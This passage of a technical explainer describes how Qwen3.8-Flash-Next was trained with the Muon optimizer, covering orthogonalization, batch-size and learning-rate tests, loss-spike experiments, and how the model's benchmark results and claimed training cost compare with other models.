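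Here η is the learning rate, the two β are constants just below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out weight decay and a small correction for the first steps. The division makes weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

Muon works on the whole matrix *W* of shape *A* × *B*. It accumulates the gradients *G* in a momentum matrix *M*, orthogonalizes the result and scales it:

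$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t = \mathrm{Orth}(\mu M_t + G_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \cdot 0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\; O_t$$

Momentum averages out the noise in individual gradients. Qwen uses μ = 0.95, so each gradient's weight halves about every 14 steps.

Orthogonalization is the new part. A matrix takes a set of perpendicular input directions and maps each one to an output direction of its own, stretched by a factor called a singular value. Orthogonalizing keeps all the directions and sets every singular value to 1. Suppose the accumulated gradient is the matrix on the left:

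$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{AdamW}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{Muon}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient stretches the direction (1, 1) by 4 and the direction (1, −1) by 2, so the weights should change along both. On its first step, AdamW divides every entry by its own size and gets a matrix of ones, which stretches (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the layer's output for (1, −1) doesn't change. Muon's update stretches both directions equally.

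In real training the imbalance is much larger. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, tracked the momentum matrices of models with 77M to 2.8B parameters. In their largest model, one singular value was often ten or more times as large as the others, so an update that followed the momentum directly would move mostly in one direction. They also found that Muon trained almost as well when its updates included only the top half of the directions, but with only the top tenth it used training text about 50% less efficiently.

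Muon dates from 2024, when researchers used it for small language models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues made it work for large ones by adding weight decay and adjusting the update size for each matrix. They estimated that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have since used it. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), Muon and its variants are now clearly more common than AdamW among the most capable models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer. Qwen's technical report gives no figure for how much Muon lowers the loss at a normal learning rate.

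The factor of 0.2√max(*A*, *B*) keeps the step size independent of the matrix's shape. An orthogonalized matrix has min(*A*, *B*) singular values of 1, so the squares of its entries add up to min(*A*, *B*), and the typical (root-mean-square) entry is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{A\,B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}$$

For an expert's 640 × 2,560 matrix, that is about 0.02, and the scaling factor of 10.1 raises it to 0.2. The constant 0.2 is meant to match the typical size of an AdamW update. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that Moonshot also uses 0.2 and DeepSeek uses 0.18. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, offers this scaling as an option. According to its documentation, developers can then reuse a learning rate tuned for AdamW.

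### Eight steps of Newton–Schulz

Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long for large matrices, so Muon approximates the result with the Newton–Schulz method. It first divides the matrix by its overall size, so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1, and then repeats this step:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

The step needs only matrix multiplications, which accelerators do quickly. It leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value σ into *a*σ + *b*σ³ + *c*σ⁵. For example, with *a* = 2, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = 0.5, a value of 1 stays at 1 and a very small value roughly doubles.

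Very small singular values therefore need many steps to get near 1. Five steps with these coefficients raise a value of 0.05 to 0.96 but raise a value of 0.003 only to 0.10, so Muon would barely update the weights in that direction. After eight steps, the smaller value reaches 0.67.

Qwen uses eight steps, with coefficients that vary by step and are optimal for eight steps. In the stress tests described below, the extra accuracy made sudden jumps in the gradient smaller and less frequent. Small-scale research often uses five steps, while *DeepSeek-V4* uses ten.

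Larger models may need more steps. Magakyan and colleagues found that the typical singular values shrink as models grow. With a tenfold increase in model size, they fall by a factor of about 1.8 in most layers, but by a factor of up to 9 in some of the last layers. The study covered only dense models, so these rates may not apply to a network of many small experts.

Orthogonalization takes little computation. Eight steps take about 32 × max(*A*, *B*) × min(*A*, *B*)² operations, or 34 billion for one expert matrix and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for all the routed experts. The batch size of the final run is not public, but Qwen's largest test model used 8.4 million tokens per batch. At that size, Flash-Next would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a batch and calculate its gradients, and orthogonalizing the experts would add less than 1%.

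### Which weights stay on AdamW

Muon makes sense only for matrices that transform one vector into another. The Qwen Team uses it for the main projections in attention and Gated DeltaNet (GDN), all the expert matrices, and the matrices that process the n-gram vectors. It trains the rest with AdamW or Adam, which is AdamW without its form of weight decay:

| Weights | Optimizer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
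| Input embedding, output matrix | AdamW | orthogonalization is impractical or doesn't help |
| N-gram tables | Adam, no weight decay | not given |
| Router | AdamW | Muon made early training unstable |
| GR's two narrow matrices | AdamW | better results |
| Attention and GDN output gates | AdamW | as good as Muon or slightly better |
| GDN's decay and write-strength projections | AdamW | one number per head, so there is no matrix to orthogonalize |

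Each token uses only its own row of an embedding table, so equalizing directions across the whole table would mix unrelated tokens. In the n-gram tables, a batch of 8.4 million tokens can use at most 42% of a table's 20 million rows per step, and weight decay would keep shrinking the rows for rare phrases between uses. This is probably why the team turned weight decay off.

The router also has a separate row for each expert, and the team suggests that the experts' scores are too independent for orthogonalization to help. Switching the router to Muon later in training caused no instability but brought no significant gain. For GR, the team blames the shape of the matrices, which are 32 times as long as they are wide.

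By the parameter count given earlier, Muon updates about 123 billion of the main network's 125.7 billion parameters. Adam updates the n-gram tables, which have another 51 billion parameters, and stores two running averages for each one. At 32 bits per number, these averages take up about 410 gigabytes during training. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) saves memory on its own n-gram tables, embedding and output matrix by replacing Adam with an update that stores only momentum and then balances the sizes of rows and columns.

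### Splitting matrices before the update

Training software often stores several matrices as one because a single large multiplication runs faster. For example, one stacked matrix produces the queries, keys and values of all attention heads. Stacking doesn't affect AdamW, which treats every number separately, but Muon would orthogonalize unrelated matrices together.

Suppose one head has the gradient (10, 0) and another has (1, 0). Both updates become (1, 0) if Muon handles the heads separately. If it handles them as one matrix, they share a single direction, and the updates become (0.995, 0) and (0.0995, 0). The second head then learns a tenth as fast as the first, only because the software stored them together. The scaling factor would also be wrong, because it would depend on the shape of the combined matrix.

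The Qwen Team therefore splits these matrices before orthogonalizing them, then rejoins the results. Splitting the attention and GDN matrices by head improved the loss and benchmark scores. Separating the experts' *G* and *U* matrices left the loss about the same and slightly improved benchmark scores. The technical report gives no figures for either change, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports better results from splitting by head and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further examples.

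### Spreading Muon over many GPUs

Large training runs save memory by dividing the optimizer's work among GPUs. The usual method puts all the parameters in one long list and cuts it into equal pieces, which can split a matrix between GPUs. AdamW can update any piece on its own, but Muon needs complete matrices. If every GPU collected the missing parts and did the whole calculation, most of the work would be redundant.

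*Canzona* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Qwen built for this. The system assigns each matrix to a single GPU and balances the assignments by estimated work. Balancing reduced the busiest GPU's work from 3.24 to 1.43 times the average. If a matrix is split across GPUs, the system gathers the gradients on one of them, computes the update there and sends the pieces back.

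On 256 GPUs, the optimizer step took 0.066 seconds, compared with 0.383 seconds for NVIDIA's method, and a full training step fell from 1.381 to 0.877 seconds. The loss curve of a 1.7B model stayed the same. Each step processed only about 131,000 tokens, so Muon took up a much larger share of the time than it would in practice, with millions of tokens per step.

Splitting matrices by head also produces around a hundred small matrices per layer, and starting a separate GPU program for each can take longer than the arithmetic. The Qwen Team therefore records the whole sequence of launches once and replays it as a unit.

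### A larger batch and a higher learning rate

Qwen refitted its scaling law because both the architecture and the optimizer had changed. The scaling law is a formula that uses experiments on small models to predict a good batch size and learning rate for a large one. The new formula, which Qwen hasn't published, predicts much larger batches and higher learning rates than the old one. The team tested these predictions on two models.

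The first test was for batch size. A model with 10.8B parameters, of which 0.89B are active, trained on 4 trillion tokens with three batch sizes, each at the learning rate that the law gives for it:

| Batch size | Approximate number of steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6M tokens (old recipe) | 317,000 | 1.5774 |
| 25.2M tokens (predicted best) | 159,000 | 1.5702 |
| 37.7M tokens | 106,000 | 1.5707 |

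Doubling the batch lowered the loss by 0.0072, although it halved the number of updates. With AdamW, very large batches usually waste data, because beyond a certain size, increasing the batch hardly makes the gradient more accurate but still reduces the number of updates. Muon tolerates larger batches, according to earlier work that the Qwen Team cites. Large batches also make it easier to use many GPUs.

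Developers often start with a small batch and increase it during training, since early gradients are useful even when they are noisy. The team tested this by raising the batch from 6.3 to 25.2 million tokens over the first 524 billion tokens. One version kept the same peak learning rate as the run with a constant batch, and the other lowered it. Their final losses were 0.00025 and 0.00035 higher than the constant-batch run's, which is within the normal variation between runs, and both needed 18.8% more steps. Increasing the batch gradually gave a brief advantage after it reached full size, but the advantage disappeared as the learning rate fell. The team therefore uses the full batch from the beginning.

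To test the learning rate, the team trained a much larger model, with 156B parameters and 7B active, on 419 billion tokens. The average covers seven benchmarks:

| Setting | Batch size | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted best | 8.4M | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
| Lower learning rate | 8.4M | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Higher learning rate | 8.4M | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Larger batch | 10.5M | 0.00201 | 60.06 |
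| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2M | 0.00068 | 56.41 |

Each of the four new settings beat the old recipe on all seven tests. Their losses are within 0.0007 of each other, so the differences among them are probably noise. The exact learning rate therefore matters little within this range, which is reassuring because the formula has to extrapolate from small models.

The old recipe's loss was only 0.0078 higher than the predicted best setting's, but its average score was 4.1 points lower. In the earlier comparison of residual designs, GR lowered the loss by 0.027 and raised the average score by 3.8 points. That comparison used a smaller model and partly different benchmarks, but well-chosen training settings seem to improve scores about as much as a major change to the architecture.

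The team had fitted the Qwen3.5 recipe to another architecture and to AdamW, so the 4.1 points measure the benefit of refitting after both had changed and aren't evidence that the recipe was bad. The shape-based scaling factor lets developers switch to Muon without retuning, but the comparison shows that the old learning rate was far from the best one for this model.

The larger batch explains only part of the increase in learning rate. Among the new settings, a batch 1.25 times as large goes with a learning rate 1.14 times as high. At that rate, doubling the batch would multiply the learning rate by about 1.5, but the new learning rate is 2.6 times the old one. The remaining factor of about 1.7 presumably reflects the new optimizer and architecture.

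### Provoking instability in a small model

A higher learning rate is useful only if training stays stable. To stress-test stability, the Qwen Team trained a 25B-A3B model at a constant learning rate, either two or four times the best rate for that model. The rate normally falls during training, but keeping it constant imitates the long time a full run spends near its peak learning rate.

The team counted a loss spike whenever the loss at one step was more than 0.1 above the median of the surrounding 201 steps. It also recorded how often the gradient's norm, or overall size, exceeded 0.5, the threshold above which the software scales the gradient down (clipping). The team aimed to match Qwen3.5 with AdamW, which had already worked at large scale.

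| Loss spikes per 10,000 steps | Twice the best rate | Four times the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 structure, AdamW | 4.3 | 183 |
| Qwen3.5 structure, Muon | 0.2 | not given |
| Qwen3.5 structure with GR, Muon | 0.2 | 0 |

At four times the best learning rate, the AdamW run exceeded the clipping threshold on 213 of 19,932 steps (about 1%), while neither Muon run did. The technical report nonetheless describes the AdamW run's clipping as continuous.

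The new recipe clearly met that standard. The size of its advantage over AdamW is less certain, because the team doesn't say whether each optimizer ran at multiples of its own best learning rate. If all three runs used the same absolute rate, based on the higher one that suits Muon, the test was harder for AdamW.

At twice the best learning rate, Muon alone prevented nearly all the spikes. To measure the gate's contribution, the team trained two other models with AdamW at three times the best learning rate. The models had the same structure and data order, and only one used GatedNorm, the gated normalization that GR was developed from. With the gate, spikes fell from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps, and the number of clipped steps fell from 256 to 20. This is the cleanest experiment in Qwen's work on stability because the gate was the only difference between the models. However, it tested the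 gate in an ordinary single residual stream, not the complete GR with four branches.

### Why a gate might prevent spikes

The Qwen Team's explanation involves outliers, values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by members of the Qwen team, studies outliers that appear in the same few channels for almost every token. In Qwen3-Next, for example, channel 1,572 has an outlier whatever the text is about. Because these values hardly depend on the input, they can't carry much information about it.

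The paper argues that networks use these outliers to control the size of everything else. Normalization divides a vector by its root mean square, so one very large value makes all the others smaller. Take a vector with four channels:

$$(1, 1, 1, 1) \to (1, 1, 1, 1), \qquad (1, 1, 1, 7) \to (0.28,\ 0.28,\ 0.28,\ 1.94)$$

Because of the 7 in the last channel, normalization shrinks the other three to 28% of their former size. The outlier, now 1.94, would dominate the vector, but normalization also multiplies each channel by a learned factor. In one of Qwen's models, this factor was close to 1 for most channels and as low as 0.004 for the outlier's channel. That would reduce the outlier to 0.008, leaving a smaller version of the three ordinary channels.

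Qiu and colleagues also derived a limit on the size of the result. If the outlier makes up a share *r* of the vector's length, and its learned factor is at most ε times the largest factor, λ, then

$$\mathrm{rms}(\text{output}) \le \lambda\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

As *r* approaches 1, the limit falls to almost nothing. In the example, *r* is 0.97 and the limit is 0.24.

If outliers have this function, removing them should harm training unless something else serves the same function. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 2B-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. When they capped all values in the residual stream at 100, training broke down. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but with frequent spikes and a loss 0.006 higher. In another test, they replaced normalization with a function that treats each channel separately, so an outlier in one channel can't affect the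 others. The largest values fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the model trained only at a much lower learning rate, and its loss was about 0.25 higher.

A gate can scale the channels down directly, so the network no longer needs outliers to do it. Adding GatedNorm to a model that already had gated attention reduced the largest values from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. In a 24B-A3B model trained on 500 billion tokens, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. The gate also helped when the team compressed weights and activations to 4 bits, because a few huge values make it hard to represent the ordinary ones precisely.

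These experiments are good evidence that outliers control scale, but they link outliers to loss spikes less directly. In the stress tests with AdamW and no gate, outliers grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the frequency of spikes rose much faster. Outliers with the gate at three times the best learning rate were smaller than outliers without the gate at the normal rate. One plausible reason for the fragility is that a single channel sets the scale of all the others. If the 7 in the example grew to 14, the other three channels would halve again, and every later layer would receive an input it hadn't been trained to handle.

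But large values don't always lead to spikes. At twice the best learning rate, the Muon runs had larger activations and a higher median gradient norm than the AdamW run, yet far fewer spikes. Muon must therefore stabilize training in some other way, which the Qwen Team doesn't explain. Gated attention, which Qwen models have used since Qwen3-Next, also removes much of the dependence on outliers. With it, the 2B model trained successfully even with all values capped at 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher. Qiu and colleagues leave open why networks need this kind of rescaling.

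### The first 276 billion tokens of the real run

The stress tests used a small model and artificially high learning rates, so the team also compared three versions of the full-size model at the real run's learning rate. All three used Muon and the same training data. GR lowered the loss by 0.026 after 276 billion tokens, and the complete recipe lowered it by a further 0.032.

The gain from GR is almost exactly what was predicted from the small models. The n-gram tables seem to have helped less than in the small tests, where tables 50 to 100 times the size of the vocabulary lowered the loss by 0.044 to 0.051. At full size, the tables and the refinements to GR together lowered it by only 0.032. But the small models had trained for much longer relative to their size, so the benefit of the tables may take time to develop.

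The three versions also differed in how large and how steady their gradients were:

| Gradient norm | Median | Exceeded on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 structure | 0.097 | 0.298 |
| With GR | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Complete Flash-Next recipe | 0.043 | 0.066 |

Only the version without GR exceeded the clipping threshold of 0.5. In the small model, Muon without GR had stayed below that threshold even at four times the best learning rate, but at full size it exceeded the threshold at the normal rate. The stress test therefore had not reproduced everything that happens in a larger model, and Muon alone left a smaller safety margin than the test suggested. The complete recipe's further improvement probably comes mainly from a change at the end of the network, where the team merged the last read of the branches and the final normalization into one gated step.

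The rest of the run had no loss spikes or unusual jumps in the gradient. Qwen also didn't need two common safeguards: a cap on the match between queries and keys in attention (QK-Clip), which Moonshot used when it trained Kimi K2 with Muon, and a cap on the values inside the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* also does without QK-Clip, so it can be avoided without GR. None of the three full-size versions used AdamW, so Muon's own contribution to loss and stability at this scale is unknown.

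## How good is the model for its training cost?

Before post-training, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores about as well as Qwen3.7-Plus, which uses almost three times as many parameters per token and was trained on about three times as much text. The Qwen Team says training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took roughly a ninth as much arithmetic. That figure is about right for the final training run, but it leaves out a good deal, and Qwen's experiments don't show how much of the reduction comes from the architecture.

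### Fourteen tests of the base model

To test a base model, researchers usually put a few solved examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. The Qwen Team did this on 11 of the 14 benchmarks in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The "lead" columns show how far Flash-Next is ahead of each of the other two models:

| Benchmark | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus | Lead | Qwen3.8-27B | Lead |
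|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 | 87.51 | 2.85 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 | 87.26 | 3.42 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.23 | 70.90 | 2.33 | 68.60 | 4.63 |
| SuperGPQA | 51.36 | 48.42 | 2.94 | 44.86 | 6.50 |
| BBH | 90.87 | 89.41 | 1.46 | 89.56 | 1.31 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 | 45.01 | 6.41 |
| GSM8K | 93.29 | 92.95 | 0.34 | 93.18 | 0.11 |
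| MATH | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 | 60.54 | 12.24 |
| EvalPlus | 78.76 | 78.06 | 0.70 | 76.05 | 2.71 |
| MultiPL-E | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 | 74.50 | 4.59 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain (software fixes) | 50.99 | 49.24 | 1.75 | 41.66 | 9.33 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 89.33 | 85.42 | 3.91 | 86.37 | 2.96 |
| MMMLU | 84.86 | 84.53 | 0.33 | 79.74 | 5.12 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 | 74.37 | 4.03 |
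| **Mean** | **76.8** | **76.2** | **0.6** | **72.1** | **4.7** |

Flash-Next beats Plus on 8 of the 14 benchmarks and is at most 2.6 points behind on the others. Half of the differences are smaller than one point, so it is fairer to call the models about equal than to call Flash-Next better. Despite its name, SWEBench-Pretrain scores only how closely the text of a proposed fix resembles the real one, without checking whether the fix works.

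Scores on several of these tests are already close to the maximum. If every model scores about 93 on GSM8K, a larger model can't show much of an advantage even if it has one. But on the five tests where all three models score below 75, Flash-Next leads Plus by an average of 1.1 points, so it probably doesn't have a general weakness obscured by high scores on the other tests.

The scores are comparable only within one table. Flash-Next scored 72.3 on EvalPlus and 81.1 on MMMLU in the Qwen Team's comparison of sparse and full attention, but 78.8 and 84.9 here. The technical report doesn't explain the differences, which may come from the prompts or from an earlier state of the model. The 6.5-point difference on EvalPlus is more than twice Flash-Next's largest deficit against Plus.

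### Where the ninth comes from

Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, two to make a prediction and about four to calculate the gradients. If Flash-Next trained on *D* tokens and Plus on three times as many, the ratio is

$$\frac{6 \times 6\text{B} \times D}{6 \times 17\text{B} \times 3D} = \frac{6}{51} \approx \frac{1}{8.5}$$

Rounding 6/17 to a third gives the Qwen Team's figure of a ninth. Qwen hasn't published either token count, and "about a third" is approximate. If the true share were between 30% and 37%, the result would be between 1/9.4 and 1/7.7.

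The one-ninth figure applies only to Qwen3.7-Plus, not to Qwen3.8-27B, the other model in the table. Qwen3.8-27B has 4.5 times as many active parameters as Flash-Next (27 billion versus 6 billion). The ratio would be one-ninth only if Qwen3.8-27B had also trained on twice as many tokens, and its token count isn't public.

The formula also leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens in attention. With sequences of 4,000 tokens, the length Qwen used for its attention test models, Flash-Next's 12 attention layers add about 5% to the total. With 256K tokens and full attention, they need more than three times as much arithmetic as all the active parameters. Sparse attention reduces this to below 10%, but Qwen used it only for the last 200 billion training tokens. Attention also shrinks less than the rest of the model from one generation to the next. If Plus has the layout of Qwen3.5, it has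 15 attention layers, only three more than Flash-Next.

Training cost doesn't fall in proportion to the number of operations. The technical report mostly gives the figure as a ninth of the training FLOPs (arithmetic operations), but in one place as a ninth of the "training cost". The cost figure calls for caution because Qwen3-Next's actual training cost was more than twice what its parameter and token counts would suggest.

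Then there are the experiments. The technical report gives enough detail to estimate the arithmetic for some of them, expressed here as the number of tokens on which Qwen could have trained Flash-Next for the same amount:

| Experiment | Runs | Equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, including gradual increases | 5 | 3.0 trillion |
| Learning rate | 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| Residual designs | 4 | 1.1 trillion |
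| Types of token mixing | 3 | 0.7 trillion |
| Two extra versions of the full-size model | 2 | 0.6 trillion |
| **Total** | **19** | **7.8 trillion** |

If Plus trained on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3, then Flash-Next would have seen about 12 trillion, and these 19 runs would add 65% to its training compute. That total still excludes the n-gram and stability experiments and the many small runs behind the new scaling law. It would be unfair to attribute all of this compute to Flash-Next, because the results also serve Qwen4, and Plus required its own development compute, which nobody has published. The one-ninth figure also excludes post-training, for which Qwen doesn't report compute.

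### How much of the saving comes from the architecture?

The technical report suggests that Flash-Next matched Plus at such a low training cost because the new design lowers the loss. Comparing the two models can't establish this, because Qwen may also have changed the training data. For example, if the team had kept only the best third of an older collection of text, much of the saving in tokens would come from that selection.

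The controlled experiments avoid this problem. These are the most relevant ones:

| Change | Model and training | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Residual instead of a single stream | 25B-A3B, 560B tokens | −0.027 | +3.8 |
| N-gram tables of 50 times the vocabulary | 300 tokens per active parameter | −0.044 | +2.5 |
| New batch size and learning rate | 156B-A7B, 419B tokens | −0.008 | +4.1 |
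| Sparse instead of full attention | full model, last 200B tokens | about 0 | +0.9 |
| Muon instead of AdamW, each at its best settings | not published | – | – |
| New training data | not published | – | – |

The gains in the last column may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total. They may also shrink in a stronger model. The 25B test models scored about 65 on MMLU, which leaves far more room for improvement than Flash-Next's 90.

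None of these experiments measured how many tokens the new design saves, although that saving is half of the claim about training cost. Merrill and colleagues did measure it for Gated DeltaNet (49% on MMLU), and Qwen could do the same for the Gated Residual and the n-gram tables.

The best evidence at full size comes from the opening phase of the real run, in which these two additions lowered the loss by 0.058 on identical data. That comparison included a 125B model with the older Qwen3.5 structure. Training this model to the end would have shown directly how much the new components contribute to the final scores, but it would have taken almost as much compute as Flash-Next itself. The components very likely account for part of the saving, but how large a part is unknown.

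### Results after post-training

Most users will run the post-trained model, and its results look different. The scores below are from the model card of August 2026, as SautronH20 reproduces it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the version of 31 July 2026, which has 284B parameters and uses 13B per token:

| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
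| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (whole code projects) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| CoWorkBench (office work) | 73.9 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 73.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 70.3 | – |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 62.5 |
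| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 91.9 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit (computer use) | 52.3 | 48.0 | 21.5 | – | – |
| Vision2Web (building websites) | 64.0 | 62.9 | 42.1 | – | – |
| RealWorldQA (photographs) | 88.5 | 85.9 | 86.9 | – | 73.9 |
| MathVision, without running code | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.3 | – | 65.5 |
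| CharXiv, without running code (charts) | 84.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 | – | 66.0 |

Flash-Next and Plus are still close on questions with a single answer. They are within 2.3 points of each other on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench and the last three vision tests. The large gaps are in agent tasks, which take many steps. Flash-Next leads by 42 points on DeepSWE, 28 on JobBench and 31 on OSWorld 2.0.

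Post-training probably accounts for much of this advantage, because Qwen3.8-27B has most of it without the Gated Residual or the n-gram tables. As a base model, Qwen3.8-27B was 4.1 points behind Plus on average. After post-training, it beats Plus by 26 points on DeepSWE, 17 on Toolathlon and 21 on Vision2Web, but still trails it on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Its improvement over a predecessor of the same size also supports this explanation. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 on DeepSWE and Qwen3.6-27B scored 13.3, according to the Qwen3.8-27B model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*. JobBench is an exception, because the 27B model leads Plus by only 6 points there, compared with 28 for Flash-Next.

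### Settings behind the scores

Some comparisons in the table are less even than they look. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and tested every model except Opus 4.6 on the corrected version. For Opus 4.6, it used the published score. The 9.1-point lead over Opus that iFeng reported is therefore the difference between scores on two versions of the test.

Coding agents need a harness, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files. On DeepSWE, Qwen ran each model in two harnesses and reported the better result. CoWorkBench is Qwen's own benchmark, so outsiders can less easily check its scores.

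For Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to decide whether each answer matched the official one. Most answers are short text that can be phrased in several ways, so a stricter or more lenient grader would change the score. This matters most when comparing the result with scores other testers have published.

Even an older model's reported scores can change from one model card to the next. Plus scored 57.6 on SWE-bench Pro and 14.2 on DeepSWE in the earlier card for the 27B model, but 55.8 and 16.5 in the card for Flash-Next. Flash-Next's lead of 0.8 points over the 27B model on SWE-bench Pro is smaller than either change, so the two are practically tied on this test.

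### What independent testers found

NVIDIA tested the model in August 2026 with 8-bit weights and with its own 4-bit version. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, has also published scores:

| Test | Qwen | NVIDIA, 8-bit | NVIDIA, 4-bit | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 | – |
| IFBench | 81.3 | 80.5 | 81.0 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.9 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 38 |
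| AA-LCR (long documents) | – | 71.9 | 74.1 | 80 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | – | 16.3 | 18.8 | 51 |

NVIDIA's results confirm Qwen's on the three tests they share. The largest difference is 1.2 points, on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA used only the 2,158 questions without images, few enough that chance alone typically shifts a score by about one point.

The SciCode scores are harder to reconcile. The test divides each problem into steps, so a tester can count either solved steps or fully solved problems. NVIDIA may have counted problems while Artificial Analysis counted steps, which would explain why one score is three times the other. The AA-LCR scores may differ because Artificial Analysis used a revised version of the test, 1.1.

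Artificial Analysis ranks models overall by combining its tests into an Intelligence Index. Version 4.3, introduced in September 2026, has ten tests, and Artificial Analysis says those with private questions or answers make up 45% of the weight. Private tests are useful because their questions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* reports that Flash-Next scored 40 on this version and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with high reasoning effort, scored 32. Based on the published weights, three tests of agents doing office and business tasks account for about 6 points of the 8-point gap. Sonnet 5 did better on SciCode, CritPt (a physics test) and AA-Omniscience (a test of factual knowledge).

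AA-Omniscience subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, and Flash-Next scored −10. NVIDIA's figure of 28.1 for the same test is probably the percentage of correct answers. If so, the model answered about 38% of the questions wrongly and declined the remaining third. With these shares, the published weights give a total of 40, which matches the model's score. None of Qwen's 14 base-model benchmarks penalises wrong answers this way.

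The model also makes up for some of its low training cost by generating a lot of text. It used 108,000 output tokens per task on the index, compared with 44,000 for Sonnet 5. At the listed prices, a task still cost less with Flash-Next ($0.37) than with Sonnet 5 ($1.79), but it took 24 minutes instead of 7. Reasoning length generally has a large effect on scores. On a later version of the index, Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 at its highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning turned off, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that score differences on the index therefore can't show which design choice caused them.

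### Where it stands in December 2026

An index score means little without its date, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones. It removed GPQA Diamond on 4 September because the best models had nearly exhausted it, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Qwen3.8-27B shows how far this lowers the scores of an unchanged model:

| Date or version | Qwen3.8-27B | Flash-Next |
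|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2026 | 52 | – |
| Autumn 2026, probably version 4.3 | 34 | 40 |
| November 2026, version 5.0.2 | 20 | – |

The August score comes from Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The score of 34 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, which also lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at 35. If these two scores and Flash-Next's are all from version 4.3, they support Qwen's ranking of Flash-Next above both models.

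If Flash-Next kept its proportional lead over the 27B model, it would score about 23 or 24 on version 5. This is a rough guess, since version 5 has different tests. For comparison, Mistral Large 4, a much bigger open model, scored 26 in early November, according to Raschka.

Flash-Next is therefore still strong for a model that uses 6 billion parameters per token, but several other open models are now ahead of it. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* reports that, among those with more than 150 billion parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 lead a newer ranking, the Progress Index, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Alibaba also has newer models of its own. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* already marks the largest hosted Qwen3.8 model, released in September, as deprecated and recommends Qwen4 Max instead.

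## What does it take to run the model?

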